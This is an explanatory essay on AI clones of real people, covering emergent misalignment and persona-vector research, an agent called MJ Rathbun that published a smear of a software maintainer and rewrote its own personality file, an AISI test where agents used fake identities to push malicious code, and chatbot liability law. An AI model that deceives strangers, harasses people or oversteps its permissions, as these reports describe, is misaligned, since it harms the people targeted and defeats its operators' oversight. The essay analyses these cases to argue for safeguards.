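When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated its own copy. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart. The researchers scored how far each model moved towards its partner, from 0 if it ended where it would have with its own copy to 1 if it ended where its partner would have with its own copy. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

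If people influence models in a similar way, the choice of model partly determines how easily a voter can get the councillor's clone to adopt his tone. This is a guess, because a debate between two programs is a poor substitute for a voter confiding in a chatbot. The models also picked up only fairly mild habits from each other, such as flattery and remarks about the conversation.

### Vectors for single traits

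The Assistant Axis treats a pirate and a flatterer alike, since both are departures from the assistant. Persona vectors, which Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025, measure one trait at a time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. A researcher describes a trait in plain words, and an automatic procedure uses the description to collect one group of replies that show the trait and another that do not. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

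persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

As an invented example, if activations averaged (4, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for plain ones, the vector would be (3, 0). An operator could then watch for replies with a high first number, or subtract some of the vector while the model writes. This looks more useful for a clone than the Assistant Axis, because it might reduce the kind of flattery GPT-4o learned from user votes without affecting the councillor's bluntness. But the two traits may overlap in the activations, so the company would have to check that reducing flattery did not also change the bluntness.

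Similar vectors can also help predict how widely a fine-tuned habit will spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 small models, each to show one of four habits, such as sycophancy or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from its default character. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts.

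The goblins came from a real product. According to the same paper, OpenAI had rewarded a chatbot for using creature metaphors while it played a nerdy character, and the chatbot then brought up goblins in conversations where they did not belong. A company that fine-tunes a clone would probably do better to use a training prompt that names the councillor instead of a generic one, because her habits would then be less likely to appear in other products built on the same tuned model.

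### Fine-tuning that changes more than its subject

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character on subjects that the training texts never mention. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security holes. The tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

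The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and co-authors selected afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports similar results from training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The researchers searched 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o for the cause and found ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. The most effective represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious,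 and weakening it made the models trained on bad advice behave better. The training had apparently strengthened a bad character that the model could already play.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven training runs that showed it, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill being taught.

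Further training on harmless examples may not remove misalignment as completely as it seems to. Wang and colleagues used 200 such examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by 44 general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used up to 10,000 harmless examples and still got malicious answers when the question resembled the original training data. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code.

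The councillor's archive contains no insecure code, but the chatbot might similarly extend her sharpness with rivals in the council chamber to subjects never discussed there. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this change could also stay hidden until a voter wrote in the language of a council debate.

These are inferences, and the related experiments have mixed results. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people. The models became broadly misaligned only when the fine-tuning made them slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is reassuring about clones trained on ordinary letters and speeches.

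In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models closer in design to a clone. They fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each on a single character, such as the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. The original model refused 98.5% of harmful requests, and the tuned copies refused 74.8% on average. Out of 520 requests, the original would fail to refuse about 8, and the average tuned copy about 131. Copies tuned on villains refused fewer requests than the others, but the average drop is too large for a few villains to explain.

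The characters' lines may differ from a real politician's archive in ways that matter, so a direct test would be worth the small expense. The company could fine-tune one copy of a downloadable model on the councillor's texts and another on a milder colleague's. It would then ask both copies and the original model the same questions on unrelated subjects, some in everyday language and some worded like a council debate.

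Such a test should cover flattery as well as hostility. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on either sycophantic or unsafe answers about one subject and tested them on others. The sycophantic models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the one they were trained on. Unsafe advice spread less to new subjects, and fine-tuning only the last three layers usually reduced the spread further. If the councillor's letters flatter local business owners, her clone may well flatter everyone.

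### Why a clone is harder to stabilise

Activation capping treats the model's default assistant character as the safe one, but an AI clone has to leave that character to speak for the councillor. A cap strict enough to block harmful characters might therefore make the clone sound less like the councillor. This is also an inference, because Lu and colleagues did not test capping on a clone, and none of their four ability tests measures how well a model plays a character. In one of their examples, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of insider-trading broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives, so capping may only partly interfere with playing a character.

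Clones can also drift towards the model's default assistant character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style and returned to their default manner. This happened faster when users brought practical tasks than when they interviewed the character. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. The decline began well before the end, which matters because few real conversations last that long.

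The models became safer as they slipped out of character. At the start of a conversation, a model playing a character complied with more harmful requests than the plain assistant did, but its refusal rate rose towards the assistant's as the conversation went on. For a clone, some of that safety would come from imitating the person less closely.

In both studies, practical requests pulled the model towards the assistant character, so their results agree more than they seem to. When a voter asks about bin collections, the councillor's clone may sound less like the councillor as the conversation goes on. A voter who confides in the clone every night may pull it away from the assistant character, which could be part of the reason CarynAI went along with its users' fantasies.

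An operator may be able to make a model speak for a person without losing the assistant, because a model that plays a character keeps some of the assistant's internal features. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-3-4B to be a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. The characters shared a core of features with the assistant and added their own manner and subject matter in later layers. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked this core. If the shared features include those behind refusals, which the study did not establish, an operator could protect them and let the rest vary.

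A training method described in *Beware of Your Po!* already does something similar. It picks out the training examples most likely to weaken a character's refusals and penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on those examples only. With this method and ten characters, Llama-3-8B refused 92.5% of harmful requests, compared with 76.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and played its roles about equally well.

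The company could also measure how far the chatbot drifts from the councillor's character instead of the assistant's. Lu and colleagues suggest using the Assistant Axis as a live warning that a deployed model is leaving its intended character. With a downloadable model, the company could average the activations over replies that the councillor had approved and raise an alarm when the activations in a conversation moved too far from that average. She would have to approve replies to angry and distressed voters as well as polite ones, or the alarm might go off whenever a distressed voter wrote.

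## Agents that act in a person's name

An alarm that detects drift is useful only if someone can respond in time. When the councillor's clone insults a voter in a chat window, her staff can delete the reply and apologise. If the clone can also send mail, publish posts or sign documents, a letter in her name may reach a contractor before anyone sees the alarm. Software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions like these is called an agent.

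The difference between a chatbot and an agent is one of degree, since a voter can act on a chatbot's false answer, and a post published by an agent is still only words. But a chatbot replies to people who asked it something, while an agent can approach people who never chose to deal with it, as happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, in February 2026.

### One clone with and without a mailbox

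Stix and colleagues suggest that operators look at three things outside the model. The deployment context is what the system is for and where it runs. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a mail account. Permissions determine what it may do with them. For example, a system might be able to read posts on a social media site but have no permission to publish any. Here is the scheme applied to two versions of the councillor's clone.

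| | Clone that only answers questions | Clone that also handles her mail |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Her public website, where it explains her views and votes | Her council mailbox, where it sorts letters, replies and arranges meetings |
| Affordances | Approved documents and a chat window | Those, plus her inbox, address book, calendar and a document-signing service |
| Permissions | Read the documents; reply to whoever is in the chat | Possibly read, draft, send, delete, accept invitations and sign |
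| A plausible mistake | It tells a voter that she opposed a cut she voted for | It promises a builder her support for a planning application |
| Repair | Correct the answer, and write to the voter if he left an address | Withdraw the promise, though the builder may already have relied on it |

The model and the persona can be identical in both columns. The first difference is the context, because a council mailbox holds letters about debts and illnesses. This context isn't high-stakes in the sense used by Stix and colleagues, whose examples are power grids and the military. But even in ordinary contexts, they advise operators to check how a fault could spread through connected systems. If the clone sends a mistaken invitation to 300 people and then answers every automatic reply, one error produces several hundred messages.

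For each affordance, they advise asking whether the task needs it and what else it makes possible. Many websites send password resets by email, so a clone that can read the councillor's mail may be able to get into her other accounts. Anyone who knows her address can also try to steer the clone, because the messages they send become part of the model's input.

Each permission in the table needs its own decision, and a company that grants them all at once for convenience has skipped most of those decisions. It can't rely on training to make up for this. Stix and colleagues give the example of Operator, an agent that OpenAI had trained to ask for consent before buying anything or sending email. A user told it only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without asking. If Operator had needed a code from the user to pay, it could not have completed the purchase on its own.

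### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers receive so much poor AI-written code that they require every change to involve a human who understands it. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The project had labelled the task a "Good first issue", meaning it suited beginners (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than he would have needed to do it himself, so that a newcomer could learn from it. He closed the proposal after seeing that Rathbun was an AI agent.

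Rathbun replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026), which reproduces Shambaugh's first account, says that the agent had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and fear for his value as a programmer, and presented invented details as fact. The database dates the incident to 11 February. "Smear" describes the post better than Shambaugh's comparison to blackmail, because the agent published its accusations without first threatening to do so.

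About six days later, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder reports that the operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it beforehand. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the file that defined the agent's personality in the last of four articles, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own through a person's computer. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, propose the changes and respond to comments. The operator had also told it to blog frequently, so that they could read what it was doing instead of getting messages. It therefore had permission to publish, even if nobody had ordered this particular post.

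The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reactions to its post, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator had taken some precautions, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, but these protected only the operator's data. The agent also ran on models from different companies at different times, so no single developer could see everything it did.

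Rathbun's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file said not to be an asshole or leak private information, and that "Everything else is fair game." None of these instructions resembles a jailbreak. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, as OpenClaw's standard version does, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote some of the file, because it contains mistakes such as "Your a", while other lines read like a model's work.

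Rathbun later posted an apology but left the attack online and went on submitting code to other projects. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and its account then went quiet. One of its last posts had "Before The Lights Go Out" in the title, which suggests that the operator switched it off deliberately.

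By then, an apology could not undo much. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. This is his own impression of comments about himself, but it shows that the attack persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, and it withdrew the article and apologised. The argument had been pointless, because the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to use, whoever had written it.

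### Which kind of "rogue"

It is uncertain whether Rathbun acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it did, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

Shambaugh's best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. He found that it had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. A person could not have kept that up, so software was clearly doing most of the work. But the activity would look the same if the operator had sent a one-line order during those first eight hours. Only the operator's logs could settle this, and nobody has published them. The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding text suggests that the operator left out a "not".

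Whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack matters a good deal for preventing a repetition, because a rule that a human must approve each post would stop only an agent acting alone. Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation makes little difference because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way, which is true for the victims.

If the operator's account is accurate, the closest explanation is bad instructions. Someone who tells an agent to hold strong opinions, blog often and reply without asking has authorised most of what followed. Bad instructions don't fully explain the post, which broke the file's rule against being an asshole. The file had no instruction for cases where that rule conflicted with the order not to stand down.

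The agent may also have written its own order not to stand down. In that case, the attack resembles Grok's malfunction in July 2025, which also followed a change, except that here the agent made the change itself and no reviewer saw it. Rathbun had also used Moltbook, a site where agents post and reply to one another, and may have picked up some of its manner there.

Little evidence suggests that the agent was pursuing a goal against its operator. It attacked a man who stood in the way of the job its operator had given it, which was to get code accepted. Nobody has reported that it resisted correction or shutdown. Stix and colleagues would presumably class the attack as a deviation, while the senators' broader definition would cover it because the agent broke a rule. The operator had lost control of what the agent published but could still switch it off, and chose not to for six days.

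Rathbun's operator could stay anonymous because the agent was not an AI clone and used an invented name. A councillor's clone would publish such a post under her name. Readers would assume the attack was hers, at least until she disowned it, and some would still think so afterwards.

### A signature that nobody was waiting for

A clone can also cause trouble while being polite. In August 2026, Reda Sadki spent three hours building an agent that spoke as Karen Watkins, his mentor and the president of his foundation's board. Sadki recounts in *Be careful, Karen* that the agent told him a document was still waiting for her signature. She had signed it four weeks earlier. The agent had access to the files that showed this, but it had relied on a list of action points that nobody had updated.

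The mistake did no harm, because Sadki knew the facts and the agent was only talking to him. If the agent had been able to send reminders, colleagues might have received one from the board's president about a matter they had already closed. Some might have prepared the document again, because people tend to act on what a president says about her own signature.

The agent's first answer contained four false statements. Sadki traced them to the agent never having opened a folder of meeting records, and he added a rule that it must read those records before making claims about decisions. The agent then stopped answering for two turns because the new rule contradicted an older one and he had not said which took priority.

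In a later test, the agent failed to mention any overdue commitments. The cause was again the list, though he first blamed the agent's design. He had marked every entry as unchecked, and another rule forbade the agent to state unchecked claims as fact. After he corrected the list, the agent's score for holding people to account rose from 0.53 to 0.67. One repeat on a scale he devised himself is weak evidence of how much the agent improved, but it is better evidence of the cause, because he changed only the list. An operator whose clone seems careless or timid should probably check its records before changing its personality.

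Sadki also asked the agent to write to the board as Watkins, saying that she had reviewed a proposal and supported it. He added that she was travelling and would approve anyway. The agent refused and suggested what he could send in his own name. Sadki considers any version that fails this test unfit for use. That is a sensible rule, but one refusal can't show that the agent would refuse every time or however the request was worded. Watkins had chatted with the agent but had not yet reviewed the private calls and board minutes he had built it from, and Sadki calls it provisional until she does.

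### Evidence of something worse

The strongest evidence that agents may deceive strangers to finish a task comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a real project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

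For this test, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) and allowed internet access. It did not tell the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs without that fault.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures do not reliably indicate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity. AISI also cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

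Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that ability, and would produce results that hold outside the experiment. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two available studies of whether models can copy themselves and keep running without help had conflicting results. For the most dangerous abilities, the reviewers doubt that a responsible experiment could ever show what would happen in ordinary use.

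AISI's test fills part of that gap, because its agents approached real people. But it has very little bearing on a chatbot that can only answer questions, which can't open accounts or write to strangers. It is somewhat more relevant to the councillor's mail clone, which could do both if the company let it. Even then, the company would normally leave the model developer's filters on and would not ask the clone to break into anything. The test is a good reason to limit what the clone can access, but it is weak evidence that the clone would plot against the councillor.

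The review also leaves out the failures most likely to affect her. Uuk and colleagues looked for systems that seek power. They excluded systems that are merely unpredictable, as well as delegated control, in which a system acts on what it believes people would approve of. An operator who answers "respond how you want" has delegated control in roughly this sense, so a cautious conclusion about power-seeking is no reassurance about an agent like Rathbun.

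### Limits outside the model

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means granting a system only the permissions its task requires. Rathbun needed to propose code but did not need a public blog, since its operator could have learned just as much from a private log. The councillor's mail clone could be allowed to read incoming letters and draft replies, but not to delete anything, change a password or use the signing service. The company should enforce these limits in the software between the model and the mailbox, not just in the system prompt.

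Some tasks require acts that are hard to undo, and a person should approve each of those acts beforehand. Approval takes time, and people do it less well when they have too much to approve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the clone drafts 100 messages a day and two contain a serious mistake. A human assistant who spends a minute on each needs 100 minutes and catches 90% of the mistakes, so one is sent about every five days. If she hurries and catches only half, one is sent every day. But if 80 of the messages are simple acknowledgements, the company can send those in fixed wording without using the model, which leaves her only 20 drafts to read and more time for each.

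She also has to approve the exact text and the recipient. If she approves "a reply to the builder" and the clone writes it afterwards, she hasn't approved what it says. For less serious messages, the company could hold outgoing mail for an hour so that staff can cancel it.

Logs should record what the clone read, what it wrote, which tools it used and who approved each act. Sadki could find his agent's mistakes within hours because he could see which files it had opened. The clone must not be able to edit its logs, since Rathbun could rewrite even the file that defined its personality. Somebody also has to watch the logs. AISI stopped its test within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

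An off switch for an agent has to stop any work that continues after the chat window closes. Rathbun ran on scheduled reminders that it managed itself, so it kept working even when nobody was talking to it. To stop the mail clone, somebody has to end its scheduled tasks, cancel its queued messages and withdraw its access to the mailbox. The councillor should be able to withdraw that access herself. To stop the clone on the website, she had to ring the company and wait. But the mailbox is hers, and the company can set up the clone's access so that she can revoke it at any time without asking anyone.

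## Moffatt v. Air Canada and the law on who answers for a chatbot

The councillor can stop the clone's next letter by revoking its access to her mailbox, but somebody may already have lost money by relying on the last one. In the best-known case on who must pay, Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. It lost and had to pay C$812.02. The sum was small, but the tribunal's reasoning makes it hard for an operator to avoid responsibility by saying that its chatbot went rogue.

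### A refund for a funeral flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to another page on the site, where Air Canada ruled out applications after the trip.

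Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt then bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November. Moffatt exchanged emails with the company into February but did not get the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

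Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) from written submissions. He treated the case as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer. In considering whether the airline was careless, he noted that it had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its site against another. For the same reason, he thought it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

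He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (By his own figures the damages should have been $20 higher, because he made two slips in addition.)

### What is left of "it went rogue"

Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not say why. Rivers took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

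The "separate legal entity" is the tribunal member's interpretation of Air Canada's argument, but a milder version would hardly have helped the airline. Employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work, so Air Canada would still have been liable if the chatbot had counted as a kind of employee. Treating it as an independent person would have given Moffatt a claim against a chatbot that had no money to pay him.

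An operator who says that a chatbot went rogue is making much the same argument. On Rivers' reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the false sentence came from bad instructions, a persistent user, a faulty update or a hostile goal, because in every case it appeared on the company's website. He did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada told him nothing about it. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably simpler than a modern language model.

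The cause can still matter when a court asks whether the operator was careless. An operator that had tested its chatbot, kept its documents up to date and read the transcripts could argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen the error. Air Canada offered no such evidence. The argument is also risky, because a court may ask why the operator let customers rely on a chatbot it calls unpredictable.

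The decision has limited authority. The tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, according to Mondaq's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt appeared without a lawyer, and a non-lawyer employee represented Air Canada. The company also relied on contract terms that it never filed, so an operator with a clear exclusion clause might do better. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially".

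The lawyer Sookman (2024) considers *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. This is a good reason to expect similar results elsewhere, even though no court has to follow Rivers's decision. Courts can reach the same outcome between a business and its customer without new law about AI.

### One false answer from a politician's clone

A politician's clone usually talks to people who are not customers. Suppose the councillor's party runs her clone on its website, as the operator. The software company is now only the vendor, and it rents the model from a developer. A shopkeeper asks whether he can repair his shopfront first and apply for a council grant afterwards. The clone says yes, in her voice. But the council pays only for work it has approved beforehand, and by the time he finds out he has spent £4,000.

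His best claim is probably against the party, whose position is much like Air Canada's. But he paid the party nothing, so he has to establish a duty of care another way. Under English law, people who take on responsibility for giving careful information can owe such a duty without a contract. A party that advertises the clone as the place to get answers about council services comes fairly close to taking on that responsibility. If it tells every visitor to confirm grant rules with the council, it has a better defence, and he will find it harder to show that his reliance was reasonable.

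The councillor did not write the answer and may have had no means of stopping it. But she had agreed to let the clone speak as "I", so the shopkeeper could argue that she had authorised it to speak for her. Her best reply would be that the party ran the clone and chose its documents. If she had configured it with the vendor, as Mark Sewards did with AI Mark, that reply would be much weaker. If somebody had made the clone without her consent, she should not be liable, and might have a claim of her own.

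The vendor had no dealings with the shopkeeper, so a claim against it would more likely come from the party, under its contract with the vendor. The result would depend on who had promised to keep the grant rules current. If the party had never sent the new rules, the vendor might owe nothing.

The model developer is the least likely to pay, since it supplied a general model and knew nothing about the grant. The vendor would have a more plausible claim against it if the vendor could show that the model's input contained the correct rule and that a new version of the model had stopped using such passages. Even then, their contract would probably limit what the developer owed.

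All of this assumes the shopkeeper can prove what the clone told him. Moffatt had a screenshot, but someone who talks to a voice clone may have no record of the call. An operator that deletes transcripts quickly to protect callers' privacy also deletes the evidence of its own mistakes.

The legal claim available depends on the false answer. If AI Mark falsely accused a rival of taking bribes, the rival could sue for defamation without having relied on the accusation. But a voter who believed the clone's reported error about Sewards' vote on benefits would have lost no money, so a claim of negligent misrepresentation would fail. Private claims therefore give an operator little financial reason to prevent false answers about a politician's record, even though these can mislead many voters.

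### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A Florida lawsuit raised the questions of whether a chatbot can be a defective product and whether free speech protects its replies, which Rivers did not have to consider. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app, where he talked to a character based on *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

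The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. As AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains, the company argued that American courts have consistently refused to hold media companies liable for harmful speech, even in cases about a minor's suicide. It also argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' speech, and that Garcia's demand for changes to the chatbots would violate that right.

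On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. MarketBeat quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive it. According to Futurism, she found that the defendants had not explained why words put together by a language model are speech. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed product liability claims against the company, Google and the founders.

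This was a preliminary ruling, and Conway left the main question open. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) notes that she rejected the free-speech arguments "at least for now". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

Her treatment of product liability is more useful for clones. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she accepted that the app is a product if the alleged defect lies in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. An app that lets children into adult conversations because it doesn't check their age has a design defect, whereas a character's opinion about a war is an expression.

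Many of a clone's failures are partly expression and partly design. If the councillor's clone misreports a vote, the sentence is expression, but the cause may be a search program that ranks an old letter above the official record, which looks like design. CarynAI's lack of a time limit was a design decision, while its sexual replies were expression that its design probably encouraged. A claimant would try to describe the fault as one of design, and would need the operator's prompts and logs to do it well. Product liability also usually covers only injury and property damage, so it would rarely help someone like the shopkeeper, who only lost money on bad advice.

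### Rules on disclosure and companionship

Legislators have also written rules that apply before anybody sues. The Article 50 row in the table is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), and the row below it is based on the European Union's amendments to its AI Act. The SB 243 row is based on the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in October 2025. China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, but the row on them shows the main duties in the December 2025 draft by the Cyberspace Administration of China.

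| Rule | Who must comply | Before release | After release | If the clone gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers; professional users of imitated voices, pictures or video | Build in a notice that the user is talking to an AI | Show the notice at first contact; label the imitation | No breach, unless it hides that it is an AI |
| EU ban on sexual imitations without consent | Providers; anyone who uses a system for this purpose | Install safeguards that reliably prevent them | Correct misuse that people observe or report | No breach, unless it produces such material |
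| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Prepare a protocol on suicide and self-harm; warn that the service may not suit some minors | Keep to the protocol; give notice that it is an AI if users could be misled | No breach, unless it misleads users about being human |
| China's rules, as drafted | Providers of services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally | Assess the safety of a new service | Remind users that it is an AI; have a human step in when a user threatens suicide | Possible breach if it makes a false promise that seriously affects the user's behaviour |

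Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content, but the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI applied from the start. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act assigns responsibility for a clone by role rather than by technical control. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, which the European Commission interprets as being responsible for deciding to use the system and how to use it. A deployer doesn't need technical control. If the councillor lived in the EU and put the clone on her own website, she could therefore be a deployer even though she could not change its prompt. She might be the provider if she had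 commissioned the clone and offered it under her own name. The developer of the rented model has no duties under Article 50 for her clone, though the Commission encourages such companies to help.

Under Article 50, one clear notice at the start of a conversation is enough in most cases, but longer or riskier conversations need reminders, for instance when users are distressed or might become attached to the chatbot. A notice buried in the terms of use does not count, nor does a vague word like "assistant". The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. Reuters found that Meta's celebrity bots insisted they were the real stars, which would have broken this rule if it had applied in 2025.

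Deployers must also label deep fakes, which are realistic imitations, for instance of a person's voice or face, that could pass for the real thing. The European Commission's examples include a politician giving a speech and an avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees. A clone that only types is not a deep fake, since the definition covers images, audio and video. Obvious satire needs only a more discreet label. People who make deep fakes for purely personal reasons don't have to label them, though the provider of their software keeps its own duties.

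A clone with a mailbox must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. This would have made it much harder for MJ Rathbun's operator to stay anonymous. If the clone publishes text on a matter of public interest, the deployer must also label the text, unless a person has checked its substance, not just its spelling, and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

National authorities enforce these rules for most clones, and anybody can complain to them. The EU's AI Office handles chatbots whose provider also developed the model, and those built into very large platforms. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower figure is the limit. A software company with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

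Article 50 requires a clone to be truthful only about what it is. The ban on sexual imitations goes further by restricting content. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person, so a clone that describes sex acts in a real woman's voice might fall under it if she had not explicitly agreed. Providers break the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of their design and they lack adequate safeguards. Under that test, "nobody programmed it to do this" would have been a weak defence for Forever Voices. Sexual role-play in text alone seems to fall outside the ban.

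California's SB 243 is aimed at chatbots like CarynAI. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, a friendly clone of a politician that remembers its callers might qualify even if nobody meant it as a companion.

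From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report on how they handle suicidal thoughts, according to Sidley's *Cal SB243 Companion Chatbots*. Operators may have more reason to worry about private lawsuits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that people injured by a violation can sue and recover at least $1,000 per violation. None of this would help the shopkeeper, because a wrong answer about a grant does not violate SB 243.

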